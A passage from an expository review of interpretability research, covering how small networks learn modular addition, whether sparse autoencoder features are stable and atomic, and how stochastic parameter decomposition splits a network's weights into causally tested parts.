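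On a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in the Pizza network's scores, and the Clock formula explained 75 per cent. Zhong and colleagues then trained networks with intermediate amounts of attention. Networks tended to be Clocks if they had more attention and Pizzas if they had less, with a fairly sharp boundary that depended on the network's width. Some may have used both methods at once.

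Many networks were apparently neither. Only 34 per cent of the successful one-layer transformers passed a strict test for arranging the numbers in circles, and only 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or twisted curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. So the best-understood example in the field covers a minority of the networks that learned the task in these experiments.

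### What the neurons do

Neither Nanda and colleagues nor Zhong and colleagues explained how the MLP block does its computation. Zhong and colleagues ran every possible input to check that the block doubles the angle. A single neuron in these networks can only apply ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, to a weighted sum. It cannot multiply two numbers or double an angle, so "multiplication" and "angle doubling" must refer to something that many neurons do together.

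The neurons could multiply by using squares. The product *xy* equals ((*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)²)/4, and a few neurons can approximate a square with straight line segments. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) builds a network by hand that adds angles this way, using eight neurons per square. The construction proves that such a network is possible, but not that training produces one.

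Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found a different mechanism in trained networks with fixed attention. Consider a simplified version with six neurons, which respond most strongly to the directions 0, 60, 120, 180, 240 and 300 degrees respectively. For 9 + 5 the average is at 210 degrees, so only the neurons for 180 and 240 are active, and they are equally active. Each one raises the scores of candidates around twice its own direction. The 180 neuron raises scores around 0, because twice 180 is a full turn, and the 240 neuron raises scores around 4, because twice 240 is a full turn plus 120 degrees. When the output layer adds their contributions, candidate 2, halfway between 0 and 4, gets the highest score, 0.43. Candidates 1 and 3 get 0.38, and candidates 0 and 4 get 0.22.

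No neuron in this example stands for 2, and none performs an addition of angles. With many neurons at evenly spaced directions, their sum approaches an integral over a full turn of φ, the angle that sets a neuron's direction:

∫ ReLU[cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)] cos(*wc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The right-hand side is the Clock's score, leaving aside the factor that weakens opposite pairs. On this reading, the MLP block estimates the area under a curve, and each neuron contributes one rectangle.

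For the main network that Yip and colleagues analysed, the estimate was off by 3 to 5 per cent, depending on the frequency. They could also guarantee from the weights alone, without running all the inputs, that the error was at most 48 to 70 per cent. They attribute the gap between this bound and the actual error to their incomplete understanding of how the network spaces its rectangles. They repeated the analysis on 151 networks. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, and in 54 of those the directions were also roughly evenly spaced. The integral describes many trained networks well, but only about a third have both properties.

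The paper also reports that the Clock formula explained 98 per cent of the variation in the main network's final scores, while the Pizza formula explained 86 per cent. Someone who went by those scores alone would have called the network a Clock, although with fixed attention it could not run one. The Clock formula fit better because each neuron had a weaker second wave, at twice the main frequency, which makes up for the Pizza's weakness on opposite pairs.

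In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues claim to fully explain a simpler network, which has no attention. In their network for addition modulo 23, each of the 512 neurons settles on one frequency, and the directions of neurons that share a frequency are evenly spread. Each neuron's contribution is noisy, but the noise cancels in the total, which they compare to a majority vote. They also show that the frequencies compete inside each neuron during training, and that the random starting values determine which one wins. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports similar patterns for a wider family of operations. However, *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) proves that training a lone neuron on the task need not produce a single frequency.

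### Are the features the primitives?

Researchers often define features as the computational primitives of the algorithm that a network runs. The best candidates for primitives here are the ten cosines and sines that the output layer reads. They are few, the network uses them for every sum, and it fails without them.

But these features are intermediate results and don't include the operations that lead from one to the next. A Clock and a Pizza both start with points on a circle and end with waves in *a* + *b*. A list of only those features could be the same for both networks and miss the difference that Zhong and colleagues found.

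An analyst could also replace the ten waves with 113 features of the form "the answer is 2", because all sums with the same answer produce nearly the same ten numbers at the output layer. Only one of these features would be active at a time, so a method that looks for the fewest active features could well select them. Checking 113 cases is also less work than checking 12,769. But these features amount to a lookup table for the last step, and they wouldn't explain how the network computes the answer from the two inputs.

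The waves are enough to explain why one answer scores higher than another. Explaining how the network produces the waves requires looking at its neurons, and a single neuron means little without the rest of its group.

### One algorithm or several

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that all these variants carry out one algorithm at a more abstract level. They model this algorithm on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, suppose a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that meet the first condition are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and those that meet the second are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists, so the number is 10.

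A prime such as 113 can't be broken into smaller factors, so the network has to approximate. The neurons of one frequency narrow the answer down to a set of numbers that are close together on that frequency's circle. Another frequency gives a different set, and the right answer is where the sets overlap. McCracken and colleagues tested this on MLPs and transformers with one to four layers by replacing neurons with the waves their theory predicts. The networks remained accurate across a wide range of training conditions. The theory also predicts that the number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and this was true of networks with trainable input vectors or more than one hidden layer. Simpler networks, such as the one He and colleagues studied, use every available frequency. McCracken and colleagues don't know why the more complex networks use fewer.

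This doesn't by itself show that Clock and Pizza are the same. McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to breadth-first search, a procedure for exploring a network of links. Programmers can implement breadth-first search with different data structures, so two programs can both use it without sharing a line of code.

In a later paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, much of the same team (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) downloaded the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and examined the inputs to the neurons at a single frequency. A true Clock has already added the angles by this point, so the inputs should lie on a circle. In both networks they filled a disc, the shape that averaging produces, and two dimensions captured over 99 per cent of the variation. The team concludes that the Clock is possible in theory but does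 not arise in practice.

That is strong evidence about the published Clock network, which was the standard example, but it leaves some findings unexplained. Zhong and colleagues measured differences between the two networks, including how their accuracy changes when only one circle remains. Nanda and colleagues also found two attention heads that appear to multiply waves in their network for modulo 113, which is hard to reconcile with a pure disc. There is probably one algorithm at the level of overlapping sets, but researchers still dispute whether there are one or two at the level of what attention passes to the neurons.

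### How the case scores

The decomposition into frequencies does best on the requirements that NAND gates and lookup tables failed to meet. It is non-trivial because it distinguishes the network that memorises early in training from the later network, even on sums that both get right. Its parts combine by an explicit rule, which also holds for the 70 per cent of sums the network never saw in training. The causal evidence is also good, although Nanda and colleagues removed the unused frequencies one at a time and all together, not in every combination.

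The network reuses the same few frequencies for all 12,769 sums, but it has only one task, so it can't show whether a part would do the same job in another task. The frequencies are also atomic only at one level of description, since explaining how they arise means breaking them down into neurons.

This example is weakest on identifiability and naming. Several accounts of the MLP block fitted its inputs and outputs, but researchers took almost two years to find one that also fitted the weights. "Multiplication" correctly described the block's output on every input, even though no neuron multiplies. The name "Clock" may not fit the network people used it for.

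Language models lack much of what made this success possible. Researchers could run the small network on every possible input, which nobody can do with text. They also knew the mathematics of the task beforehand, and once they had thought of Fourier transforms, the structure was easy to see. No equivalent mathematics is known for deciding which of three flats to rent. The network also had only one task and a single circuit for it. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis took a great deal of manual work, and that larger models use more and larger circuits for harder tasks. Some of what a language model does may have no compact procedure behind it. A celebrity's date of birth, for example, has to be memorised, and a lookup table could be the correct decomposition for such facts.

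Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) write in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* that, even for modular addition, it is still unclear how training selects these Fourier circuits from the data. They offer an explanation based on the statistics of the training examples.

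## Whether features are indivisible

Researchers have no known mathematics to guide them, so they have to extract a language model's features from its activations. Whether the extracted features are indivisible depends partly on how the network stores features.

The usual assumption is the *linear representation hypothesis*, which treats an activation vector as a weighted sum of directions:

f(*x*) = Σ *z*ᵢ(*x*) *a*ᵢ

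Here f(*x*) is the vector for input *x*, *a*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, and *z*ᵢ(*x*) is how strongly that feature is present, which is zero for most features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". Its vector should include the directions for tennis, each player, a decisive victory and an event in England, but not the one for cats.

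A vector of 4,096 numbers can have at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but language models appear to represent far more features than that. The features' directions must therefore overlap, which is called superposition. For example, a network with two dimensions might represent three features, with directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. If only the first feature is active, the activation is (1, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and dropping the negative values leaves only the correct feature. If the first two features are equally active, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the correct features can still be identified, but at half their strength. If all three are equally active, they cancel out to (0, 0) and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at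 a time.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions from the activations alone. Its encoder takes an activation *h* and gives each entry in the dictionary a strength, which is zero for most entries. Its decoder multiplies each entry's direction by its strength and adds up the results to produce a reconstruction *ĥ*. Training adjusts both to reduce

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λS*

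The first term is the reconstruction error. The penalty *S* grows with the number of active entries or with their strengths, and *λ* sets its weight. Many newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the *k* strongest entries for each activation.

The researcher chooses the dictionary's size and sparsity. Nothing in the procedure checks whether an entry matches something the network uses, so *entry* here means what the SAE learned, and *feature* means what the network represents. The claim that features are atoms becomes testable if good SAEs learn the same entries.

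### Entries that split and entries that go silent

Features in a small dictionary often split into more specific ones in a larger dictionary. For example, one early dictionary had a single feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. A larger dictionary for the same network had three, for letters, digits and encoded text within base64. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, cite this as a standard case of *feature splitting*. An analyst with only the small dictionary would have called the base64 feature atomic. Some researchers decompose a network's parameters rather than its activations partly to avoid this problem.

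A related failure, called *absorption*, follows from the sparsity penalty. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) uses the example of a dictionary with one entry for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Describing "lion" properly takes both entries, but the lion entry is enough by itself if its direction already includes the direction for L. Training favours this arrangement because the reconstruction is equally good and the penalty is lower. The L entry then fires on "lemon" and "lamp" but not on "lion". Someone reading the words that activate it would see nothing wrong, because the exceptions don't appear among them.

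Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for such gaps. They gave a language model passages on which an entry fires, had it write ten similar ones, and checked whether the entry fired on those too. Of the entries they tested, from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 had clear meanings by an automated score. But 82 of those fired on no more than half of the new passages, including 23 that fired on no more than a fifth. Human judges, who did not know where each passage came from, rated 79 per cent of the new passages on which entries failed to fire as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 per cent of genuine examples, so poor imitation does not explain the failures.

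That is only about 6 per cent of the clear entries. However, Tian and colleagues had to exclude nearly four fifths of their sample, including rare entries, so the entries that remained were probably the simpler ones. They also found that average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, so a larger dictionary is not necessarily a better list of parts.

### Larger dictionaries and compound entries

Leask and colleagues call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic. They tested whether SAEs find such a set, using eight dictionaries with 768 to 98,304 entries for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, and two dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B.

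To test for completeness, the researchers moved entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, a method they call *stitching*. If an added entry improves the smaller dictionary's reconstruction, it carries information that was missing. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller dictionary already contained that information, which is now counted twice. As a shortcut, they sorted entries by their *cosine similarity* to those in the smaller dictionary, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. Of the 1,536 entries in the larger dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest dictionary, which has 768 entries. One of the 657 fires on the phrase "make sure". Where it fires, the error is 22 per cent higher than elsewhere for the smaller dictionary and 13 per cent higher for the larger one.

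Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete. Features could still be indivisible, since a larger dictionary might contain more of them. But some entries in larger dictionaries looked like compounds of two or more entries in a smaller one, which suggests that those entries can be divided.

Sparsity can explain this as well. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, a dictionary of six entries can describe a blue square with "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can have an entry for each combination. It is sparser, because a blue square takes one entry instead of two, but its entries are less basic. The same thing can happen in the two-dimensional network above. When its first two features are active together, the activation points at 60 degrees, and a fourth entry pointing that way would reconstruct it alone.

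To look for compounds, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the first one's dictionary. This *meta-SAE* reconstructed the directions of 49,152 entries from a dictionary of 2,304, using four on average for each. It split an entry for Albert Einstein into scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The meta-SAE accounted for 55 per cent of the variance in the directions. To check that the parts made sense, they gave a language model the descriptions of an entry's parts and asked it which of five entries the parts belonged to. It chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing.

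This is good evidence that many entries of a large dictionary are not atomic, though 45 per cent of the variance remains unexplained. Some of the decompositions are also odd. The entry for the Android operating system was split into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. It is hard to see the cities as part of the concept, though they may reflect where the technology industry is based.

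Whether Einstein should count as one part depends on the level of detail specified. Splitting the entry would help explain why a model answers that Einstein was a scientist, because one of the resulting parts should also be active for other scientists. It would do little to explain how the model recalls his date of birth. Leask and colleagues similarly recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task. They remain unsure whether canonical units exist, and their tests did not include the very large dictionaries that some companies have trained.

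### Different seeds, different entries

Some variation with dictionary size is expected, because size is a choice, but the random seed should not matter at all. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random starting values. They then paired the entries of two dictionaries to maximize total similarity. They counted an entry as shared if its encoder and decoder were both paired with the same counterpart, at a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

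About 42 per cent of entries were shared when the dictionaries had about 32,000 entries for one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. The figure was 30 per cent for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 entries. Across nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the entries in any one appeared in none of the other eight. The threshold of 0.7 is fairly generous, since it allows two directions to be about 45 degrees apart, although unrelated directions in a space this large would be nearly at right angles.

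Many of the unshared entries seemed to have clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict when it would fire with about 87 per cent accuracy. Its counterpart under another seed had a similarity of 0.10 to it and fired on stray characters inside longer words. A clear meaning is therefore not evidence that an entry is a unit of the network.

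The result depends on the type of SAE. SAEs with a sparsity penalty were more stable than those that keep the *k* strongest entries, and earlier studies of smaller dictionaries with a penalty had found over 90 per cent overlap. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active entries reduced it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, but should not be read as a list of what the model "truly" uses.

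Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, asked what distinguishes the entries that return from those that don't. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries and a different seed. On average, an entry had a match in about 75 per cent of the other runs. Many entries had a match in nearly every run, a smaller number had one in almost none, and relatively few fell in between.

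The stable entries also contributed more to GPT-2's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed entries from the reconstruction, put the result back into the model and measured how well it predicted the next token. Removing stable entries worsened the predictions far more, even though the researchers removed four unstable entries for each stable one because unstable entries fire less often. The word "substring" appears in automated descriptions of 39 per cent of the unstable entries and 11 per cent of the stable ones, while "phrase" appears for 4 and 32 per cent respectively. The instability that Paulo and Belrose found may therefore be concentrated in entries that matter little individually, though this evidence comes from a much smaller model than Llama.

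### Features with more than one dimension

According to Gerasimov and colleagues, the unstable entries are more than noise. Individual entries do not reappear when the seed changes, but together they occupy much the same region of the activation space under every seed. The circle in the modular addition network shows how this can happen. A cosine and a sine give the coordinates of each point on it, but rotating both axes by 20 degrees gives another pair of coordinates that describes the circle equally well. Two SAEs could therefore recover the same plane with different axes.

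Language models seem to store some information in a plane rather than along a single direction. Leask and colleagues mention earlier work in which a group of SAE entries for GPT-2 place the days of the week on a circle. Going from Monday to Tuesday changes both coordinates, and neither coordinate means much without the other. If anything here is indivisible, it is the plane. An SAE has to represent the plane with single directions and could do so in several ways, so the directions it learns may depend on the random seed. Paulo and Belrose suggest this as a possible explanation for their results.

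Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with known features. When the features shared a region with few dimensions, SAEs recovered the region but not the individual directions. The evidence from GPT-2 is suggestive but not conclusive. The unstable entries cover about 60 per cent of the available dimensions, compared with about 80 per cent for the stable ones, so the region they share is smaller but still has far more than two dimensions.

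Such cases weaken the claim that every feature is a single direction, but they don't settle whether features are atomic, because an atomic feature could span several directions.

### The argument for a unique set of atoms

Peng and colleagues argue that much of this variation should be expected if atomic features exist. Their argument starts with a theorem, which assumes that every activation is exactly a sum of at most *K* directions from a dictionary of *M*, and that these directions differ enough for the sum to determine which ones went into it. Given sufficiently rich inputs, no other dictionary can reconstruct every activation exactly with fewer than *K* directions each. A dictionary with fewer than *M* entries needs at least 2*K* of them for some input, and one with the same *M* and *K* must be the original dictionary in a different order.

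This would make the features atomic in a strong sense, because no more economical set could replace them. The theorem still allows alternative sets that are larger and no sparser, but there would be little reason to prefer them.

The "rich" condition requires that, for every possible group of *K* features, some inputs contain exactly that group, with strengths that vary freely rather than in a few fixed patterns. Even with only 1,000 features and ten active at a time, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ groups. No finite set of texts can meet the condition exactly, so it is an idealisation, and what matters is how well real text approximates it.

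It fails for the coloured shapes because each input has one colour and one shape, always in the same proportion. A dictionary with entries such as "blue square" can then describe every input with one entry instead of two, which the theorem otherwise rules out. If some inputs were strongly blue but only vaguely square, a single "blue square" entry could not describe them. Whether large dictionaries end up with compounds or atoms therefore depends on how freely features combine in the text used to train the SAE.

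The theorem concerns perfect dictionaries of the right size, which nobody has. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a second result, the *recovery principle*: a dictionary that is too small still recovers atoms, starting with the most common ones, and larger dictionaries recover more. They illustrate it with a person who must describe what they see each day in a very limited vocabulary. The person sees a tree by a sidewalk outside their window, and could save a word by inventing "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree standing alone, they would then have to invent "nosidewalk" and say "nosidewalk sidewalktree". The ordinary words "tree" and "sidewalk" would work better than the two invented ones. Common concepts that also occur apart therefore tend to get their own word.

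The proof again requires that, for any two features, some inputs have one without the other, and that the SAE allow about the right number of active entries. Even then, it guarantees recovery only of atoms that are much more common than all the atoms beyond the dictionary's capacity combined. If the frequency of atoms varies inversely with the square of their rank, the guaranteed number grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more atoms than the proof guarantees.

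Real concepts also violate the first condition, since every dog is a pet but not every pet is a dog. Peng and colleagues extend the principle to such hierarchies, but the extended theory determines only when each entry is active, not its exact direction. For example, the activation 2 × pet + 1 × dog equals 3 × pet + 1 × (dog − pet), and both versions have the same entries firing on the same inputs. An analyst who removed the dog entry would subtract "dog" in one version and "dog − pet" in the other, with different effects on the network.

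### Testing the atomic theory

The theory makes three predictions that go against the usual view of splitting. Entries of small dictionaries should persist in larger ones, dictionaries trained on different texts should share entries, and a large enough dictionary should have both general features and their special cases. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a text into a vector that can be used for search or comparison. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 entries on the vectors for 90 million texts.

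To test the first prediction, Peng and colleagues took the dictionaries with 4,096 entries and looked for matches in each of the five larger sizes. When they compared the entries' directions, 72.6 per cent of entries in the Gemini model and 69.4 per cent in Nemotron had a match in all five. The figures fell to 59.7 and 66.4 per cent when they matched entries by when they fired. Common entries were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. The exact percentages don't test the theory, because it predicts that many entries will persist but not how many.

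For the second prediction, they trained dictionaries on different collections of texts, including one based on Wikipedia and one without it. The dictionaries shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their entries. The baseline was principal component analysis (PCA), an older method that finds the directions along which data vary most. Its directions had a median overlap of 1 per cent and a maximum of 15 per cent. PCA's directions depend heavily on the particular data, so the low overlap shows that similar data alone would not make every method agree.

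The third prediction produced the most surprising result. Peng and colleagues looked for an entry that fires on words beginning with "a" and others that fire on narrower prefixes such as "ab". For each prefix, the table shows the percentage of words on which the best general entry in a Gemini dictionary fired.

| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100 | 96 | 88 | 99 |
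| 2,048 | 100 | 24 | 34 | 39 |
| 131,072 | 100 | 95 | 93 | 98 |

In the middle-sized dictionary, separate entries for "ab", "ap" and "as" almost entirely replace the general one. In the largest dictionary, the general entry reappears and fires alongside them. Researchers who stopped at the middle size, 2,048 entries, would have concluded that the general feature had split permanently.

Peng and colleagues explain this by comparing entries to molecules. Suppose a network has atoms for pet, dog and cat. An SAE with only one entry for these atoms learns roughly "pet". With two entries, it does best with "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no single entry fires on both animals. With three, it can learn all three atoms.

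However, when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active entries as the largest, the general entry no longer disappeared and returned. They suggest that splitting may come mainly from limiting active entries too strictly. If so, the table is weaker evidence about dictionary size than it appears, although it supports the broader claim that splitting comes from how the SAE was trained rather than from the network.

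This may also explain part of the disagreement with Leask and colleagues. Their GPT-2 dictionaries grew 128-fold, but the average number of active entries rose only from 35 to 44. Peng and colleagues raised their limit on active entries from 32 to 128 as their dictionaries grew. They argue that an SAE with many entries tends to learn compounds such as "Einstein" if it can use only a few entries at a time. Tian and colleagues' results slightly support this, since entries missed fewer relevant passages when more could be active.

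Paulo and Belrose's results are harder to reconcile with the theory, because in Pythia a higher limit made dictionaries *less* consistent between seeds. Both findings could be true if each network has a correct limit and the Pythia runs exceeded it. But nobody knows the correct limit for a real model, so the theory's defenders can attribute almost any failure to the wrong setting.

The two groups also decompose entries in opposite directions. Leask and colleagues explain entries of a large dictionary as combinations of a few more general ones. Peng and colleagues treat the entries of their largest dictionary as stand-ins for atoms and explain the smaller dictionary's entries as combinations of those. For instance, one entry in their dictionary of 4,096 fires on the word "transform", the Transformers films and electrical transformers, and they break it into separate entries for each. Success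 in either direction doesn't show which entries are basic, because overlapping directions can usually be written in terms of one another.

A better test is whether entries overlap less once the dictionary is large enough, as they should if compound features have been split into atomic ones. The median similarity between entries for different a-prefixes fell from 0.144 in a dictionary of 32,768 entries to 0.008 in one of 131,072. This is evidence for atomic features, but it comes from a single family of features, all related to spelling.

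Even if the theory is right, its atoms need not be simple concepts. The largest Gemini dictionary has 114,762 pairs in which one entry is a special case of the other. Some pairs form chains, such as food, potatoes and hash browns. All three would be atoms, in the sense that none of their directions is a sum of the other two.

### Other definitions of an atom

In *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) define atoms by their geometry. Like Peng and colleagues, they assume that each activation is a sum of a few directions from a large set. They also require the directions to be nearly at right angles, so that an analyst can detect or change one without disturbing the rest. Using the limit on overlap described earlier, they report that over 99.8 per cent of their atoms meet the condition for a unique description, compared with 68.2 per cent of features from published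 dictionaries and 0.5 per cent of neurons.

Those figures are weaker evidence about atomicity than they seem, because a dictionary can meet the condition even if a different one fits just as well. Peng and colleagues' theorem is stronger because it states that the dictionary is unique. Hu and colleagues did not compare dictionaries trained from different seeds, as Paulo and Belrose did when they found that the learned features differed.

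Their measure of angles is also partly fitted to the result it is meant to test. They have a sound reason for using a new measure. Stretching the activations and adjusting the weights to match leaves the model's output unchanged, so ordinary angles have no special status. But they derive the new measure from the dictionary they are testing. When a dictionary has exactly as many independent directions as the activations have dimensions, the measure makes those directions perpendicular, whatever they are. A larger dictionary does not pass automatically, but it still influences the measure used to test it.

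Hu and colleagues also used narrow data, training their SAEs on 20,391 activations per layer, all for entities in a dataset of facts. A large enough dictionary could reconstruct such a set by giving every example its own entry. But the best dictionary size grew more slowly than the number of examples, which suggests that the SAEs were finding some shared structure.

Zhang and Wang want dictionary entries to match concepts one to one. They agree with Peng and colleagues that a dictionary with too few entries will mix concepts, but they are less optimistic about adding more, since an SAE with too many entries for the concepts available may duplicate some concepts or leave entries unused.

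They found that the most active entries are less clear and more often duplicated across over 600 SAEs. They divided each SAE's entries into four groups by their share of the total activity. A language model read a description of each entry and ranked three passages by how strongly they should activate the entry. It got the order exactly right 61.8 per cent of the time for the most active quarter and 64.1 per cent for the rest. In the median SAE, the most active quarter had 1.64 times the average number of near-duplicates.

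This fits poorly with the recovery principle, under which SAEs should find the most common atoms first. However, the gap in clarity is small, and two of the seven types of SAE did not show it. An entry can also account for a high share of the activity without being common, if it fires strongly on few inputs. The duplicates are a more serious problem for counting atoms. In one SAE for Pythia, Zhang and Wang found an entry that fires on "the" and another that fires on possessives such as "whose". The two almost never fired together, but their directions had a similarity of 0.74. Adding either direction to the model's activations raised the score of the same next word, "aim", by about the same amount. Whether these entries count as one feature or two therefore depends on whether features are distinguished by their effect on the output or by when they fire.

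### From stable features to cognitive primitives

Even if Peng and colleagues are right that their embedding models contain a stable set of atomic features, this would not show that those features are the units of a decision. An embedding model produces a vector, which the features describe, rather than choosing between outputs. Peng and colleagues matched entries by their directions and by when they fire, but did not remove any to see what would change. They suggest testing the residual streams of language models next.

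Stable features could also reflect the texts more than the models' processing. Dictionaries of 131,072 entries for the Gemini and Nemotron models shared about 11,000 features, including ones for mechanical bearings and trade tariffs. These topics recur in human writing, so any method that summarises texts compactly is likely to represent them. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a study in which SAEs produced plausible descriptions even for transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. Comparing trained and untrained embedding models would show how much of the stability comes from training.

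The experiments on GPT-2 and Pythia come closer, because they changed activations and measured the effect on the next token. Removing stable entries made GPT-2 predict worse, so at least some stable features matter to its output. But this result is an average over many entries and tokens, so it doesn't show which part was responsible for any particular decision.

A feature could also be stable, atomic and necessary without being the operation an analyst is looking for. Like the distance lookup in the route problem, a "rent" feature would serve quite different procedures, such as comparing flats by rent alone or weighing rent against location, and a model would need it for either one.

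## Whether the parts do the causal work

A part can be easy to read without affecting the decision, like the road lengths that a network encodes but doesn't use when it chooses a route. A part that does affect the decision can also seem to have no effect when another part hides it.

### Two parts that cancel

Suppose one part of a network raises the score of "Rome" by 3 on some input, and another part lowers it by 3. Removing either part alone changes the score by 3, but removing both leaves it unchanged, so an analyst who only tests removing both might wrongly conclude that neither part has an effect.

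A common way to test a circuit is to keep the parts on the analyst's list and remove all the others at once. This tests only one combination of removals, and 20 supposedly unused parts have 2²⁰ (1,048,576) combinations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) requires the output to stay the same for all of them, even when a part is only partly removed. Removing just one of the two cancelling parts changes the output, so both belong on the list of parts that the network uses for that input.

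This requirement rules out some decompositions that reveal nothing about how the network works, though it may seem excessive because the network never runs with only one of the two parts. Bushnaq and colleagues defend it with an absurd decomposition that passes the easier test of removing all the unused components at once. Each training text gets its own component, which reproduces the network's output on that text and is declared unused on all others. A filler component, declared unused everywhere, makes the components sum to the network's real weights. Removing all the unused components leaves only the one made for the current text, which gives the right output by construction, so the decomposition is just a lookup table. It fails the stricter test because keeping some of the components made for other texts spoils the output.

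Explanations that pass the stricter test can also be combined. Suppose one set of parts explains the model's answer to one question, and another set explains its answer to a second. A network containing both sets should still answer both questions, but it will do so only if the parts added for one question don't interfere with the answer to the other.

### Splitting the weights

Researchers developed this test while decomposing a network's weights rather than its activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the approach with a method called attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which treats all the weights as one long vector and splits it into a sum of vectors of the same length, called parameter components. In the paper's example, a network has learned that the sky is blue. The weights that encode this fact may be scattered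 over many neurons and layers, but together they form a single vector. Removing that vector should change the output only on texts where the network uses the fact.

There are endless ways to write a vector as a sum, so Braun and colleagues train the components to meet three criteria:

- *Faithfulness*: the components add up to the network's original weights.
- *Minimality*: as few components as possible reproduce the output on any one input.
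- *Simplicity*: each component involves as little computational machinery as possible.

Faithfulness here concerns the weights, whereas causal faithfulness concerns what happens when an analyst removes parts. The criteria come from the *minimum description length* principle, which holds that the best description of some data is the shortest one. They exclude the trivial answers of listing all the neurons, which is perfectly accurate but unnecessarily long, and treating the whole network as one component, which satisfies the first two criteria but fails on simplicity.

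For each input, APD first estimates how much each component affects the output. Testing every combination would take too long, so it uses gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes when a component changes slightly. It then adds up only the *k* components with the highest estimates, runs the network with the resulting weights, and adjusts the components to bring the output closer to the original network's. To keep components simple, it penalises their *rank*, the number of independent directions in a matrix's output.

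Braun and colleagues tested APD on three toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew, including one that computes more functions than it has neurons and one that spreads each function over several layers. APD recovered the mechanisms in all three with small errors.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) explains why Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) would not work on a language model. Each component is as large as the whole network, so storing 1,000 components takes 1,000 times the memory. The researcher also has to choose *k*, the number of components active on each input, in advance, and APD found the right mechanisms only within a narrow range of settings. Finally, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters, but gradients often poorly predict the effect of removing a component entirely.

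### Random masks

Their replacement, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), splits each weight matrix into *subcomponents* of rank one:

*W* ≈ Σ *u*ᵢ*v*ᵢᵀ

A subcomponent measures how much of the direction *v*ᵢ is in its input and writes that amount of *u*ᵢ to its output. The direction *u*ᵢ is the same for every input.

A matrix can have more subcomponents than dimensions, which allows for superposition. The earlier network, for example, stores three features in two dimensions, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Two subcomponents, such as one for each coordinate, would be enough to rebuild the matrix that writes these features, but the second and third features would then need both. With three subcomponents, one for each feature, every feature needs only one.

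SPD replaces the gradient estimates with a *causal importance* between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input, written *g*. A value of 1 means that the network needs the subcomponent there, and 0 means that it should be possible to remove any amount of it. Small auxiliary networks learn to predict these values. During training, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a random mask:

*m*ᵢ = *g*ᵢ + (1 − *g*ᵢ)*r*ᵢ

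Here *r*ᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1, so the mask lies between *g*ᵢ and 1. A subcomponent stays at full strength if its *g* is 1 and can end up at any strength if its *g* is 0. Training adjusts both the subcomponents and the predictions of *g* to reduce the difference between the masked network's output and the original network's. A separate penalty pushes the values of *g* down, because otherwise the predictors could output 1 for every subcomponent, marking them all as important.

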